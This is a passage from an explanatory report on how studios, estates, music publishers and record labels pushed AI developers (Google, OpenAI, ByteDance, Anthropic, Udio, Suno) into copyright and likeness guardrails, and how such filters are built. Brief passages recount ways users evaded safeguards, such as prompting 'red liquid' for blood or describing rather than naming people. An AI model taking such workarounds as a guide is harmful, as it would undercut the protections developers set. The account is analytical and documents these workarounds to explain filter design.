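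A better explanation may be that Google started from the titles in Disney's letter. TheWrap's examples from the letter include *Frozen*, *Moana* and *Star Wars*, but not Mickey, Minnie or Donald. But they also leave out Bambi and Spider-Man, so the match is only partial. Google hasn't explained how it chose what to block.

Gemini also still drew Shrek, who belongs to DreamWorks and its parent, NBCUniversal. Testing Gemini with prompts can't show whether Google acted on Disney's demands about training.

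### ByteDance and Seedance 2.0

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, opened its video generator Seedance 2.0 to testers in China on 7 February 2026. The first complaint came two days later and was about privacy. Pan Tianhong, founder of the media outlet MediaStorm, showed that the model could closely imitate his voice after he uploaded only a photograph of his face.

ByteDance had suspended a Seedance 2.0 feature that turned photos of people's faces into their personal voices by 10 February, according to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026). Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* reports that the company also blocked uploads of celebrities' faces and required users to verify their identity before making videos of themselves.

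Hollywood's objections began when ByteDance officially launched Seedance 2.0 on 12 February. A clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt on a rooftop went viral, and the Motion Picture Association accused ByteDance of using US works without permission "on a massive scale", AFP reported. Disney and Paramount Skydance sent cease-and-desist letters within days. On 15 February, ByteDance promised to strengthen its safeguards. Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026) describes the safeguards as blocks on famous characters and on deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos of real people.

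On 20 February the Motion Picture Association sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, its first to a major AI company. The association wrote that it needed "far more than general statements" and gave ByteDance a week to list in writing the steps it had taken, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). By then Warner Bros. Discovery, Netflix and Sony Pictures had also sent letters.

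ByteDance planned to launch Seedance 2.0 globally in mid-March, with a version for businesses and an app for consumers, but put the launch on hold, according to EMARKETER's *ByteDance delays Seedance 2.0’s global rollout amid Hollywood IP pushback*. CnTechPost's *ByteDance suspends global launch of Seedance 2.0 amid Hollywood copyright clash* (2026) cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that engineers were adding safeguards against further violations. Sources close to ByteDance confirmed the pause on 16 March, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026).

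The delay was short. ByteDance began offering the model to paying users of CapCut, its video editor, in seven countries in Asia and Latin America, and by 25 March it was adding more countries. Japan followed on 31 March and the United States on 7 April (CapCut, *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0*, 2026). US users got the model three weeks after two senators wrote to ByteDance asking it to shut the model down (Office of Senator Peter Welch, *Welch, Blackburn, Urge ByteDance to Immediately Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’*, 2026).

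The international version of Seedance 2.0 had more restrictions. Users could not make videos from images or footage of real faces, and ByteDance added technology to block unauthorised use of protected works. It also embedded an invisible watermark to trace videos shared elsewhere. ByteDance's cloud division applied similar limits for business customers and gave approved customers a library of more than 10,000 virtual people to use instead of real ones, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100+ countries*.

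### The memorandum of 17 August

Nearly six months after its letter, the association signed a memorandum of understanding with ByteDance. Such a memorandum records what the parties intend to do and may or may not be legally binding. This one covers the Seedance video and Seedream image models, which ByteDance offers through TikTok, TikTok's US joint venture, CapCut and the Dreamina app.

Few terms of the agreement between the Motion Picture Association and ByteDance are public. Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) describes a "shared framework" for maintaining strong guardrails, and both sides promise to keep working together. They did not share specifics, according to TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*. The announced terms do not include a list of protected characters,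 a required blocking rate, a testing method or a penalty for falling short.

The memorandum also doesn't resolve the association's complaint that ByteDance trained on studio films without permission, and it doesn't grant a licence, as The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* points out. The article adds that ByteDance could quietly loosen the guardrails, because outsiders don't know what they are.

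ByteDance made at least some of the changes before the deal was signed. When the MPA announced the deal, it credited two newer models, Seedance 2.5 and Seedream 5.0 Pro, with better protections. It also said that ByteDance had taken its feedback and added guardrails, according to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026).

The association's role was closer to regulation than a single letter is. It set out what it wanted, searched social media for violations, had members who could sue, and then advised ByteDance on its guardrails. Companies often settle legal disputes in private, and ByteDance signed voluntarily, but users had no part in the talks and can't read the terms.

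### Faces and voices

Similar demands have come from people who own no film or character. After Sora 2's launch, users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. changing his "I Have a Dream" speech. His estate complained about "disrespectful depictions", and in mid-October 2025 OpenAI agreed to take the videos down, according to MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent*. OpenAI also stopped Sora from generating new ones and said that representatives of other dead public figures could ask for them to be excluded too, though living people were excluded unless they opted in.

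The actor Bryan Cranston alerted SAG-AFTRA to possible abuses of Sora, and the union raised them with OpenAI. OpenAI then announced that performers and other individuals could decide whether and how Sora simulated them. OpenAI, the union and the talent agencies also backed the NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law on digital replicas. OpenAI's policy had required living people to opt in to the use of their likenesses from the start, so the main change for them was probably stronger enforcement.

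OpenAI had faced a similar complaint in May 2024, when it demonstrated a ChatGPT voice called "Sky" that sounded like Scarlett Johansson. It withdrew the voice after she objected, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025). ChatGPT's other voices remained available. OpenAI said a different actress had recorded Sky and that it had not meant to imitate Johansson. US courts have sometimes let singers sue over deliberate imitations of their voices, but no court decided whether Johansson had such a claim.

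### Midjourney and MiniMax

Some companies did not meet the studios' demands, and the studios sued them. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025. They said in their complaint that they had first asked Midjourney to stop, or at least to adopt the kinds of blocks other AI services used, and that it had ignored them. Warner Bros. Discovery sued Midjourney in September 2025, and the same month all three studios sued MiniMax over its Hailuo video generator.

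Disney and Universal argued that Midjourney could easily block their characters because it already blocked content such as violence and nudity. This is a strong argument against any claim that filtering is impossible, since a company that can check prompts for violent words can also check them for "Darth Vader".

Midjourney could easily add a broad block on characters' names, but blocking only infringing images would be much harder. Software can often recognise nudity from the picture alone, whereas whether a picture of Darth Vader is lawful can depend on how it is used.

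Disney made a related argument against Google, pointing out that competitors already had safeguards. Each company that complies makes it harder for the next to say that compliance is impractical.

The suits have so far produced less visible change than the letters. Midjourney kept offering its generator, and in July 2026 it was still contesting the studios' claims. Warner alleged that Midjourney had lifted an earlier restriction on turning infringing images into videos. The cloud-storage agreement gives the studios evidence, but it doesn't restrict what the model can draw. The May ruling in the MiniMax case only let that suit continue.

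### Did the demands cause the changes?

Some changes to models follow complaints by coincidence, because developers constantly revise new products and rights-holders complain about many of them. The timing is stronger evidence that a complaint caused a change when the change also closely matches what the complainant asked for.

Google's case is the clearest evidence among the large cases that a demand changed a deployed model. In February 2026, Gemini refused to draw Disney's Elsa but still drew Shrek, which Disney doesn't own. A new model version or a general copyright policy should have affected both characters. Google's refusal message also gave the "concerns" of other companies as the reason. Disney says that months of less formal complaints had achieved nothing before it sent its demand letter.

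The pending deal with OpenAI is a possible rival explanation because it was also specific to Disney, but it may explain only when Disney sent the letter, and it doesn't give Google a separate reason to comply. According to Haughton, an industry source suggested that Disney may have sent the letter to rein in other AI companies before announcing the deal. The deal may also have made the letter more threatening. Once OpenAI had agreed to license the characters, Disney could more easily argue that Google's free images harmed a real market, which counts against fair use.

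The cause of OpenAI's reversal on Sora is less clear. The association's statement came too late to have caused it, but OpenAI had been hearing from rights-holders privately. According to Field, Altman told reporters that the change came from talking to stakeholders, and that people had reacted more strongly to the videos than to images.

In *After successful Sora PR, Sam Altman switches from opt out* (2025), a post on his blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, law professor Edward Lee called OpenAI's switch from an opt-out policy for Sora predictable. He suggested that the company had orchestrated the controversy to get media attention. OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, told Bloomberg Law that the launch was "absolutely not a press stunt" and that the company had consulted rights-holders before and after it.

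Chang had an obvious reason to deny that it was a deliberate stunt, but such a stunt would have been risky. OpenAI was already defending many copyright suits, and a plan to attract attention with other companies' characters would have given plaintiffs good evidence of wilful infringement. Even if Lee is right, OpenAI must have expected owners to object strongly enough to make the reversal believable. Lee's theory would mean that OpenAI decided to give way earlier, but owners' power would still help explain the decision.

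OpenAI also had commercial reasons to give owners more control. It had approached Disney and other entertainment companies about working together the year before, and it signed the Disney deal two months after the reversal. Altman wrote in his post that users were generating far more video than expected and that OpenAI would "somehow" have to make money from it. Owners probably influenced the decision, but it isn't possible to tell from public evidence how much was due to their legal threats and how much to OpenAI's hope of doing business with them.

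In March 2025, users flooded social media with ChatGPT images in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. Despite plenty of criticism, OpenAI continued to allow the styles of studios while refusing those of individual living artists. Copyright doesn't protect a style, so critics had a much weaker legal threat than they later had over Sora's characters. This suggests that public anger is less effective without a legal claim behind it, but it is only one comparison, and the Ghibli images were also good publicity.

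ByteDance's first restrictions came before the studios' letters and addressed the privacy problem that Pan had demonstrated. Its later blocks on characters match what the studios asked for, but Japan's government had also raised concerns about anime characters, so it is difficult to attribute those blocks to the studios alone.

The cause of the delayed launch is less certain. No Film School's *Seedance 2.0 Suspended* suggests that technical problems or the cost of computing might explain it. But The Information's sources linked the delay to the studios, and ByteDance released the model with new copyright filters soon afterwards. ByteDance also launched it in dozens of other countries before the United States, where the studios could most easily sue, though the company's long-running political troubles in Washington could have contributed to that decision. The senators' letter could not have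 caused the initial pause, because they sent it on 17 March, after reports of the pause had appeared.

The likeness cases are simpler because in each, one estate or actor complained about one voice or face and OpenAI removed it. The Midjourney and MiniMax cases are harder to compare with the others because the studios tend to sue companies that have already refused to cooperate, so these cases don't show that letters work better than lawsuits. Google and ByteDance may have complied partly because they had seen what happened to Midjourney.

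| Case | Who demanded what, and when | What the company changed | Time taken | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 characters | Studios and agencies objected to opt-out around the launch on 30 September 2025 | OpenAI promised opt-in-style controls and blocked well-known characters | 3 days to the promise, about a week to visible blocks | No announced change to training |
| Character.AI | Disney told it to stop using Disney characters, September 2025 | Removed chatbots based on them | Within weeks | Probably the underlying model |
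| Google | Disney demanded an end to infringing outputs and to training on its works, December 2025 | Gemini refused many Disney characters | About 2 months | Mickey, Minnie, Donald and Shrek still worked; no announced change to training |
| Seedance 2.0 | Studios, then their association, demanded safeguards, February 2026 | ByteDance limited real faces, filtered characters and delayed the global launch | 3 days from launch to a promise, under 6 months from the association's letter to the memorandum | Training dispute unresolved; guardrail details secret |
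| Martin Luther King Jr. | Estate objected to Sora videos, October 2025 | OpenAI removed videos and stopped new ones | Under 3 weeks from launch | Other estates had to opt out |
| Bryan Cranston | Cranston and SAG-AFTRA sought protection from Sora, October 2025 | OpenAI strengthened consent controls | About 3 weeks from launch | Opt-in rule for living people already existed |
| "Sky" voice | Scarlett Johansson objected to the resemblance, May 2024 | OpenAI withdrew the voice | About a week from the demonstration | ChatGPT's other voices |
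| Midjourney | Disney and Universal sued in June 2025, Warner in September | No court-ordered block on characters | Suits unresolved | Generator stayed available |
| MiniMax | Disney, Universal and Warner sued over Hailuo, September 2025 | No court-ordered block on characters | Suit unresolved | Generator stayed available |

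## What rules do licences and settlements impose on models?

Settlements and licences turn a company's own policy into an obligation to somebody else. They can also contain rules that are not in copyright law. Anthropic has promised the music publishers suing it that it will keep its guardrails on song lyrics, and a judge can enforce that promise. Google, by contrast, could let Gemini draw Elsa again without breaking any agreement it has made public.

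### The Concord stipulation

The publishers filed *Concord v. Anthropic* in October 2023 and a month later asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is pending. They wanted Anthropic to keep its guardrails and to stop training new models on their lyrics. At a hearing in November 2024, Judge Lee strongly recommended that the two sides agree on the guardrails themselves, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains “already implemented Guardrails”*. On 30 December, the parties filed a stipulation, an agreement that becomes binding when the court approves it, and Lee signed it three days later.

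The operative part of the *Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) is less than a page long.

1. Anthropic keeps its existing guardrails in its current models and products.
2. It applies consistent guardrails to text input and output in new language models and products.
3. It may change the guardrails if the changes "do not materially diminish" how well they work.
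4. While the case is pending, the publishers may tell Anthropic in writing that the guardrails are failing to stop output that copies or adapts their lyrics, in whole or in part.
5. Anthropic must respond "expeditiously" and investigate, and the publishers must cooperate in good faith.
6. Anthropic must then explain in detail when and how it will fix the problem, or state clearly that it won't.
7. The publishers may ask the court to intervene quickly, and the court can enforce the agreement.

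The agreement works in part like supervision by a regulator, since Anthropic must investigate the publishers' notices and answer in writing, as a bank must when its supervisor sends a complaint. It also covers models that Anthropic had not yet built, whereas damages for past infringement would have dealt only with what Claude had already done. The lawsuit listed 500 compositions, but the publishers may send notices about any lyrics they own or control, which they say cover millions of songs.

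The publishers still lack most of a regulator's powers. They can't write new rules, fine Anthropic or inspect how the guardrails work. The agreement defines the guardrails only as measures by which Anthropic "asserts that it seeks to prevent infringing outputs". It doesn't specify what share of infringing outputs they must block or how to test them, so the standard is whatever Anthropic had built by the end of 2024. If Anthropic refuses to fix a failure, a judge decides what to do. Content ID gives rights-holders more direct power, because YouTube will block a matching video when the owner tells it to.

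Lee denied the part of the publishers' request that the agreement covered, because the agreement had made it moot, and Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing. The law firm Pillsbury calls the agreement a partial injunction. Although the court did not order one, the difference matters little in practice because Anthropic accepted the court's authority to enforce the terms.

Under the third clause, Anthropic may tighten its guardrails as much as it likes, but it risks a dispute whenever it loosens them. In principle it could allow more lawful quotation, because the clause protects only the guardrails' ability to stop infringement. But Anthropic would have to be confident that a more permissive filter didn't also let through complete lyrics more often. If Claude refuses to help a critic quote two lines of a song, the critic has no right to send a notice. Neither side has to publish the notices or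 replies.

The agreement changed little in Claude, since Anthropic promised to keep guardrails it already had. The company told PYMNTS that the stipulation was consistent with its existing priorities, while the publishers called it "a positive step forward" and stressed that their suit continued. Its main effect was to make it harder for Anthropic to weaken the guardrails later. The right to send notices ends with the case. The promise to maintain the guardrails has no stated end date, although agreements that replace a preliminary injunction normally last only until the final judgment.

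The stipulation did not settle the dispute over training. In March 2025, Lee refused to bar Anthropic from training on the lyrics while the case continued, so the publishers obtained a rule only about outputs.

### Disney's licence to OpenAI

On 11 December 2025, Disney and OpenAI announced a three-year licence covering Sora and ChatGPT's image generator. Disney said users would be able to make short videos and images with over 200 characters from its own films and from Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars, along with their costumes, props, vehicles and settings.

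Sora often refused prompts about these characters at the time. Users who asked for Mickey Mouse saw a warning about "similarity to third-party content", according to The National's *What Disney and OpenAI's Sora deal means for Mickey Mouse* (2025), though some found wordings that got around it. So the licence would have let OpenAI relax an existing guardrail. In Roytburg's *OpenAI and Disney just ended the ‘war’ between AI and Hollywood* (2025), Matthew Sag similarly said that AI companies can either filter aggressively or make deals with the owners.

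Disney's licence to OpenAI did not cover performers' faces or voices, to which the performers may have their own rights, so the announcement limited it to "animated, masked and creature characters". Darth Vader could appear in full armour, which hides the actor's face, but Han Solo and Luke Skywalker could appear only in animated or illustrated form. Users also couldn't make long-form videos, according to Axios' *Walt Disney to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, license characters for Sora* (2025).

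Axios reported that a "voluminous brand appendix" listed situations in which Disney did not want its characters to appear, and that a committee from Disney and OpenAI was to monitor users' creations for violations. *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* cites a New York Times report that sex, drugs, alcohol and encounters with other companies' characters were off limits. A user could therefore have put Mickey Mouse in a spaceship, but not in a bar or in a scene with SpongeBob.

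None of these distinctions comes from copyright law, which doesn't treat a picture of Goofy differently because he is holding a beer. Disney would point out that an owner may refuse permission for almost any reason, and that contracts for toys and lunchboxes have long included similar rules. But the appendix would have governed what millions of people could ask a general-purpose tool to draw, whereas a toy licence governs a manufacturer.

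In *From Template to Cautionary Tale*, Cherlow and Shraga (2026) suggest that Disney could also have objected to videos in which its ageless characters grow old or die, or in which friendly characters fight. They ask whether Disney might have limited some videos shortly before releasing a related film. This is informed speculation, since the companies never published the appendix. Cherlow represents studios in such disputes.

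Accounts differ on whether the deal allowed training. *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* says it let OpenAI train Sora to depict the characters, but Cherlow and Shraga report that it expressly barred training on Disney's works. Their later account fits better with Disney's lawsuits, in which the company argues that training without permission is illegal. A licence limited to outputs would have let Disney earn something from the characters without weakening that argument.

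Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, said that OpenAI's rights would be exclusive for only the first of the three years, according to RightsTech's *Disney’s OpenAI deal is exclusive for just one year* (2025). During that year, Google could not have bought an equivalent licence, so it would have had to block the characters or risk a lawsuit. Disney had sent its letter to Google the day before it announced the deal. Cherlow and Shraga think Disney meant the timing to show that it would "reward permission and punish presumption".

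The payments were unusual because Disney, the rights-holder, agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, the developer. Disney would also receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares at a set price. TheWrap's *Bob Iger Insists $1 Billion OpenAI Deal Is Not a Threat* quoted Iger as saying that "there's a license fee associated with it". Bloomberg Law later reported that OpenAI was paying entirely in warrants, not cash. Both statements could be true if Iger counted the warrants as the fee.

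### What happened to the deal

The companies announced the deal before they had negotiated the final contracts. On the evening of 23 March 2026, teams from Disney and OpenAI were working together on a project linked to Sora. Thirty minutes after their meeting, the Disney team learned that OpenAI was dropping Sora, according to an unnamed source in a report carried by CGTN (2026). The source called it "a big rug-pull". OpenAI announced the decision the next day.

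Disney did not make the $1 billion investment, and Sora's users never received the licensed characters. Cherlow and Shraga suggest that the delay before the launch may be instructive, because the companies had to settle how to control outputs, protect the brand and enforce the rules. The deal is good evidence of what a powerful owner asks for when it gives permission, but it provides no evidence of how well the brand rules would have worked or how users would have reacted.

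After Sora closed, Disney said it would keep engaging with AI platforms (Broadcast, *Disney says it will "continue to engage with AI platforms"*). In August 2026 it agreed with TikTok to bring fan-made shorts about its characters to its streaming service, Disney+ (Lang, 2026, *Disney And TikTok Partner On Fan-Made Shorts For Disney+*). This replaced the part of the OpenAI plan that would have put selected fan videos on Disney+.

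In November, Disney announced that it would work with Adobe on generative models tailored to Disney's properties (Manfredi, 2026, *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*). Such an arrangement may give an owner more control than the Sora licence did, because the owner can help decide what goes into the model and who can use it. The owner also has less need to police a model that somebody else built for the public.

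### Udio and Suno

Record labels have reached settlements that restrict users more than Disney's licence would have. In June 2024, the three major record companies sued Udio and Suno, two services that generate songs from text prompts, for copying recordings to train their models. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. The two companies planned a subscription service for 2026, using models trained on licensed music, according to Bloomberg Law's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025).

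Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, said that subscribers would be able to remix their favourite songs and combine different songs or styles, and that artists could decide how the service used their music, Newsday reported. But subscribers would not be able to download the results or take them outside the service, an arrangement the companies call a "walled garden".

Udio applied that rule before the new service launched. It stopped downloads as soon as it announced the settlement, and many paying users appeared to leave, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. The company acknowledged "the pain it causes to you" on Reddit, then gave users 48 hours to retrieve songs they had already made. The existing service would stay open during the transition with added "fingerprinting, filtering, and other measures", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit,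 strikes deal for licensed AI music platform*.

The download ban was far too broad as a rule against infringing outputs, because it applied to every song, whether or not the song resembled a recording that Universal owned. Someone who had generated a synth-pop song about their dog could no longer save it, even though no one owns the genre.

The restriction makes more sense as a compromise over training. Universal argued that Udio had built the whole model by copying recordings illegally, and if a court had agreed, the damages could have destroyed the company. The settlement keeps Udio's songs off other services, where they could compete with Universal's artists for listeners and royalties. Universal could reasonably regard that as a mild condition for letting the company survive. The users it affected had not copied anything, although they had been using a model that Universal said was unlawful.

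Warner settled with Suno in November 2025 on looser terms. The companies said Suno would introduce licensed models in 2026 and retire the existing ones. Free users would be able to play and share songs but not download them. Paying users would get a limited number of downloads a month and could buy more, while subscribers to Suno's professional editing tool would keep unlimited downloads. Artists could choose whether to let users generate music with their names, voices, likenesses or compositions.

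Udio banned downloads while Suno rationed them, even though the labels had made nearly identical claims against both. Bargaining power is a more likely explanation than the law alone. Suno was much larger and had raised $250 million from investors days before it settled, so it could better afford to keep fighting. Universal, which had settled with Udio but was still suing Suno, may also have wanted stricter terms than Warner did.

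Both deals also show how a settlement over training can change what a model produces. Suno agreed to replace its models, which goes further than adding a filter to an existing one. A licensed model might be trained on less material from artists who stay out of the catalogue, in which case some limits on its outputs would come from gaps in its training data. The contracts are private, so outsiders know only the restrictions that the companies chose to announce.

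### Indemnities

Several AI vendors offer business customers an indemnity, which is a promise to cover their legal costs and damages if they face copyright claims over a model's output. The promise usually has conditions that reflect the vendor's own legal worries, and customers have to follow them to stay covered, even if no rights-holder has ever contacted them.

Microsoft's conditions are among the most detailed. Late in 2023 it extended the promise it had made to Copilot users to customers who build their own products on OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. These customers control more of the system, so Microsoft published a list of "required mitigations":

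- The customer must give the model a standing instruction not to infringe copyright.
- The customer must test the product for output that reproduces other people's material, deal with any significant problems, and keep a report that Microsoft can ask for if someone makes a claim.
- Products that generate text must use filters that block known protected text and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules.
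- Products that generate code must use a filter that either blocks code matching public sources or labels it with its licence, which the customer must then follow.

When Microsoft adds a requirement for an existing service, customers generally have six months to comply if they want to stay covered. Microsoft can therefore update the rules for all of these customers at once, which a court judgment or a cease-and-desist letter could not do.

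The arrangement works much like section 512. A customer may legally switch the filters off, just as a website may ignore a takedown notice, but it then loses its protection. For example, a company that makes software for music teachers might have a strong fair-use argument for quoting a verse in a lesson. But to offer that feature, it may have to give up Microsoft's protection for the product and pay to defend any claim itself. A large customer might take that risk, but a small one probably won't.

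In return for accepting these conditions, customers get valuable protection against copyright claims. A small firm can't easily judge whether a paragraph of generated text copies a book, and Microsoft can spread the cost of lawyers and filters across all its customers. Any insurer would also be reckless to cover a customer who deliberately used the product to copy novels. It is less clear whether the conditions need to block lawful quotation too, and Microsoft has little reason to find out, because it would have to pay if the model wrongly reproduced a work but not if it wrongly refused a request.

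### News licences and citations

News licences add to models' outputs more than they restrict them. According to Cherlow and Shraga, OpenAI has signed agreements that let it draw on articles from publishers including the Financial Times, The Atlantic, Vox Media and Le Monde. When OpenAI announced the Financial Times deal in 2024, it said ChatGPT would show users attributed summaries and quotations with links to the newspaper.

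OpenAI may also have offered partners more prominence. In May 2024, the trade magazine Adweek reported on a leaked sales presentation in which OpenAI promised "priority placement" in conversations to publishers who joined its partnership programme. The presentation doesn't show whether ChatGPT later gave them that placement.

The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, looked for signs of such an effect in a study published in January 2026. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity 100 news questions and examined more than 2,500 links in their answers. The Guardian, which has a licence with OpenAI, appeared in nearly 60% of ChatGPT's answers, and the Financial Times also appeared often. The Telegraph, the Sun and the Daily Mail appeared in fewer than 4%.

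OpenAI's partners may not have gained those citations through their licences. A publisher without a licence may also block crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. If it does, the assistant may not cite it simply because it can't access the publisher's pages.

The BBC blocked the crawlers that ChatGPT and Gemini rely on, and neither assistant cited it. AI Overviews and Perplexity cited the BBC despite its objections. Because the publisher is the same in each case, the BBC's quality or popularity can't explain the difference. Access is a much better explanation, although the assistants also differ in how they choose sources.

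No comparison isolates the effect of payment as cleanly. The Guardian publishes a lot of news in English and doesn't charge people to read it, so ChatGPT might cite it often without any deal. The Financial Times has a strict paywall, so its high ranking more strongly suggests that a licence had an effect. But the licence may have helped by giving ChatGPT access to the articles, without OpenAI telling the system to prefer them.

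OpenAI's partners appear more often in ChatGPT than several major British newspapers without deals, and a licence can plausibly raise a publisher's visibility by giving the assistant access to its content. But the study can't show how much a deal increases a publisher's prominence. A better test would follow the same publishers before and after they signed, and compare them with similar publishers that had no deal but left their sites open to crawlers.

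A licence doesn't guarantee good citations either. In March 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave ChatGPT ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner had a deal with OpenAI, and asked it to identify the articles. It identified one correctly but didn't provide a link. ChatGPT has improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence of its accuracy now, but it shows that signing a licence doesn't by itself change what a model does.

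### Rights accretion

Each of these agreements binds only the parties and their customers, but may affect what courts later expect of others. The law professor James Gibson described this process in *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (2007).

Suppose a film director wants to shoot a scene in a room with a painting on the wall. Fair use might well cover the painting, but nobody can be sure, and a lawsuit could delay the film's release, so the director pays for a licence. Other directors do the same, and paying becomes normal. When someone eventually films a painting without permission and is sued, the judge has to consider the effect on the work's potential market. The painter can now point to an established market for such licences and count the missing fee as harm. The painter's right has grown without any new law from Congress, because cautious people paid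 for permission they may not have needed.

Courts have sometimes counted lost licence fees as harm when deciding whether copying is fair use. In 1994, a federal appeals court did so when it ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles for their files. The court counted the publishers' lost fees partly because a clearing house already sold permission to make such copies. A dissenting judge objected that this was circular, since Texaco would owe a fee only if its copying was not fair use.

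Judges also disagree about whether lost licensing fees count as harm in AI training cases. Judges Alsup and Chhabria refused to count them in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, but Judge Bibas gave weight to a potential market for training data in *Thomson Reuters*. The Copyright Office also thinks that lost licensing should count against fair use where a market exists or is likely to develop. Under that approach, each deal an AI company signs to avoid a lawsuit could weaken the fair use defence of the next company that refuses to pay.

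Disney's deal with OpenAI could have had a similar effect on outputs. Cherlow and Shraga argue that it "demonstrated that a lawful alternative existed to unlicensed copying". But the deal is weak evidence of a market, because the licence was paid for in warrants, the companies never completed it, and no customer used it.

Gibson's argument can extend to guardrails. If most developers block famous characters out of legal caution, a court may come to see blocking as ordinary care and a developer that doesn't block as reckless. Disney has already made a version of this argument, when it told Google that Google's competitors had safeguards.

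Rights-holders can reasonably reply that copyright exists so that creators can sell permission to use their work, so a growing market for licences is a sign that the system is working. The statute tells judges to consider the "potential market", and it would be perverse to ignore one that already exists. Otherwise a company could refuse to pay, argue that no market existed because nobody paid, and use the work for free. OpenAI and Microsoft also employ excellent lawyers, and they may buy licences simply because they think the material is worth the price, not because they fear being sued.

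Whether a licence fee is good evidence depends on what the buyer was paying for. A company that buys a licence for near-exact images of Elsa probably needs permission, and its fee is reasonable evidence of what that permission is worth. A news licence may also buy a live feed, access behind a paywall and an end to a legal threat, so its price doesn't show that training on freely available articles requires a licence.

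The reply is weakest for uses that owners would never license. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court said that parody causes no relevant loss of licence fees, because few creators will license attacks on their own work. Disney's brand appendix shows that it was not willing to sell permission to depict Mickey Mouse drunk, so a satirist who draws him that way hasn't deprived it of a fee.

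## How is a demand turned into a filter or a refusal?

Suppose Disney has sent a letter to the developer of an image generator, and a user types "Elsa from *Frozen* drinking coffee, for a birthday card". The prompt passes through several pieces of software before the user sees a picture, and the developer can block the request at almost any of them. The developer can also change what the model has learned so that it can't draw Elsa well.

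Developers rarely publish how long these changes take, so the times below are rough estimates from the work involved.

| Measure | Time to add after a letter | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of names | Minutes to days | Stops innocent uses of a word and misses descriptions |
| Prompt rewriting | Days | Gives users something they didn't ask for |
| System instructions | Hours to days | The model applies the rule inconsistently |
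| Trained refusal | Weeks | The refusal spreads to requests that the policy allows |
| Output matching | Days with an existing system, months without one | Catches chance resemblances or misses altered copies, depending on the threshold |
| Removal from the training data or the trained model | Months | The model still knows the work from other sources, or loses lawful knowledge along with it |

OpenAI almost certainly couldn't have retrained Sora in the week or so it took to block famous characters. Gemini's uneven blocks on Disney characters suggest that Google used a list of names, but Google had two months, which was enough time for several of these measures.

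### Checking and rewriting the prompt

A blocklist is a list of words or phrases that a program looks for in each prompt. An engineer could add "Elsa" within minutes of reading the letter. But Elsa is also a common first name, so the list would block a card for a grandmother named Elsa, and adding "Frozen" would block pictures of frozen peas. Blocking only prompts that contain both words would avoid those mistakes but miss "the snow queen with the blonde braid".

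OpenAI ran into the same weakness when it tested an earlier image generator, DALL·E 3. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that users could ask for "red liquid" to get around the block on blood. Testers also got pictures of famous people by hinting at who they were without naming them. OpenAI concluded that it needed several layers of checks.

A classifier, a program trained to sort text or images into categories, handles such descriptions better. OpenAI used classifiers to screen prompts for the image generator it released in April 2026, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). For the next version, released in September, a language model checked each request against OpenAI's policies, according to the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*.

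That change could shorten the time between a rights-holder's demand and a block. A classifier usually needs new training examples before it can enforce a new rule, but a language model can often apply one as soon as an engineer adds it to the written policy. OpenAI hasn't said this was its reason for the change.

The software can also rewrite a prompt instead of refusing it. In DALL·E 3, ChatGPT rewrote each request before passing it to the image model, removing public figures' names and making branded objects generic. It changed "LeBron James" to "a professional basketball player" in a prompt that showed him as a jockey. A similar system could change "Elsa" to "a queen with magical powers over ice".

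The user then gets a picture, but may not know why it shows the wrong person. Rewriting the prompt can also change things that nobody objected to. When OpenAI had ChatGPT add more varied people to vague prompts, a scene about tiny potato kings gained a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles. An early version of DALL·E 3 also sometimes responded to generic prompts by drawing public figures the prompts hadn't named.

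### Instructions and trained refusals

Developers give most models standing instructions, called a system prompt, which the model receives with every request. A developer could add "do not draw Disney characters" on the day the letter arrives. The model then has to interpret the rule, and it might accept a request for a card for a girl called Moana one day and refuse it the next. The instruction also applies only to products that include it, so an outside company that builds on the same model may need its own.

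A developer trains a refusal into the model itself by showing it many requests paired with the answers the developer wants, and adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it answers that way. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Respect creators and their rights" among its rules for model behaviour. OpenAI gave two examples, a request for a song's lyrics and a request for the text of a paywalled article, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*.

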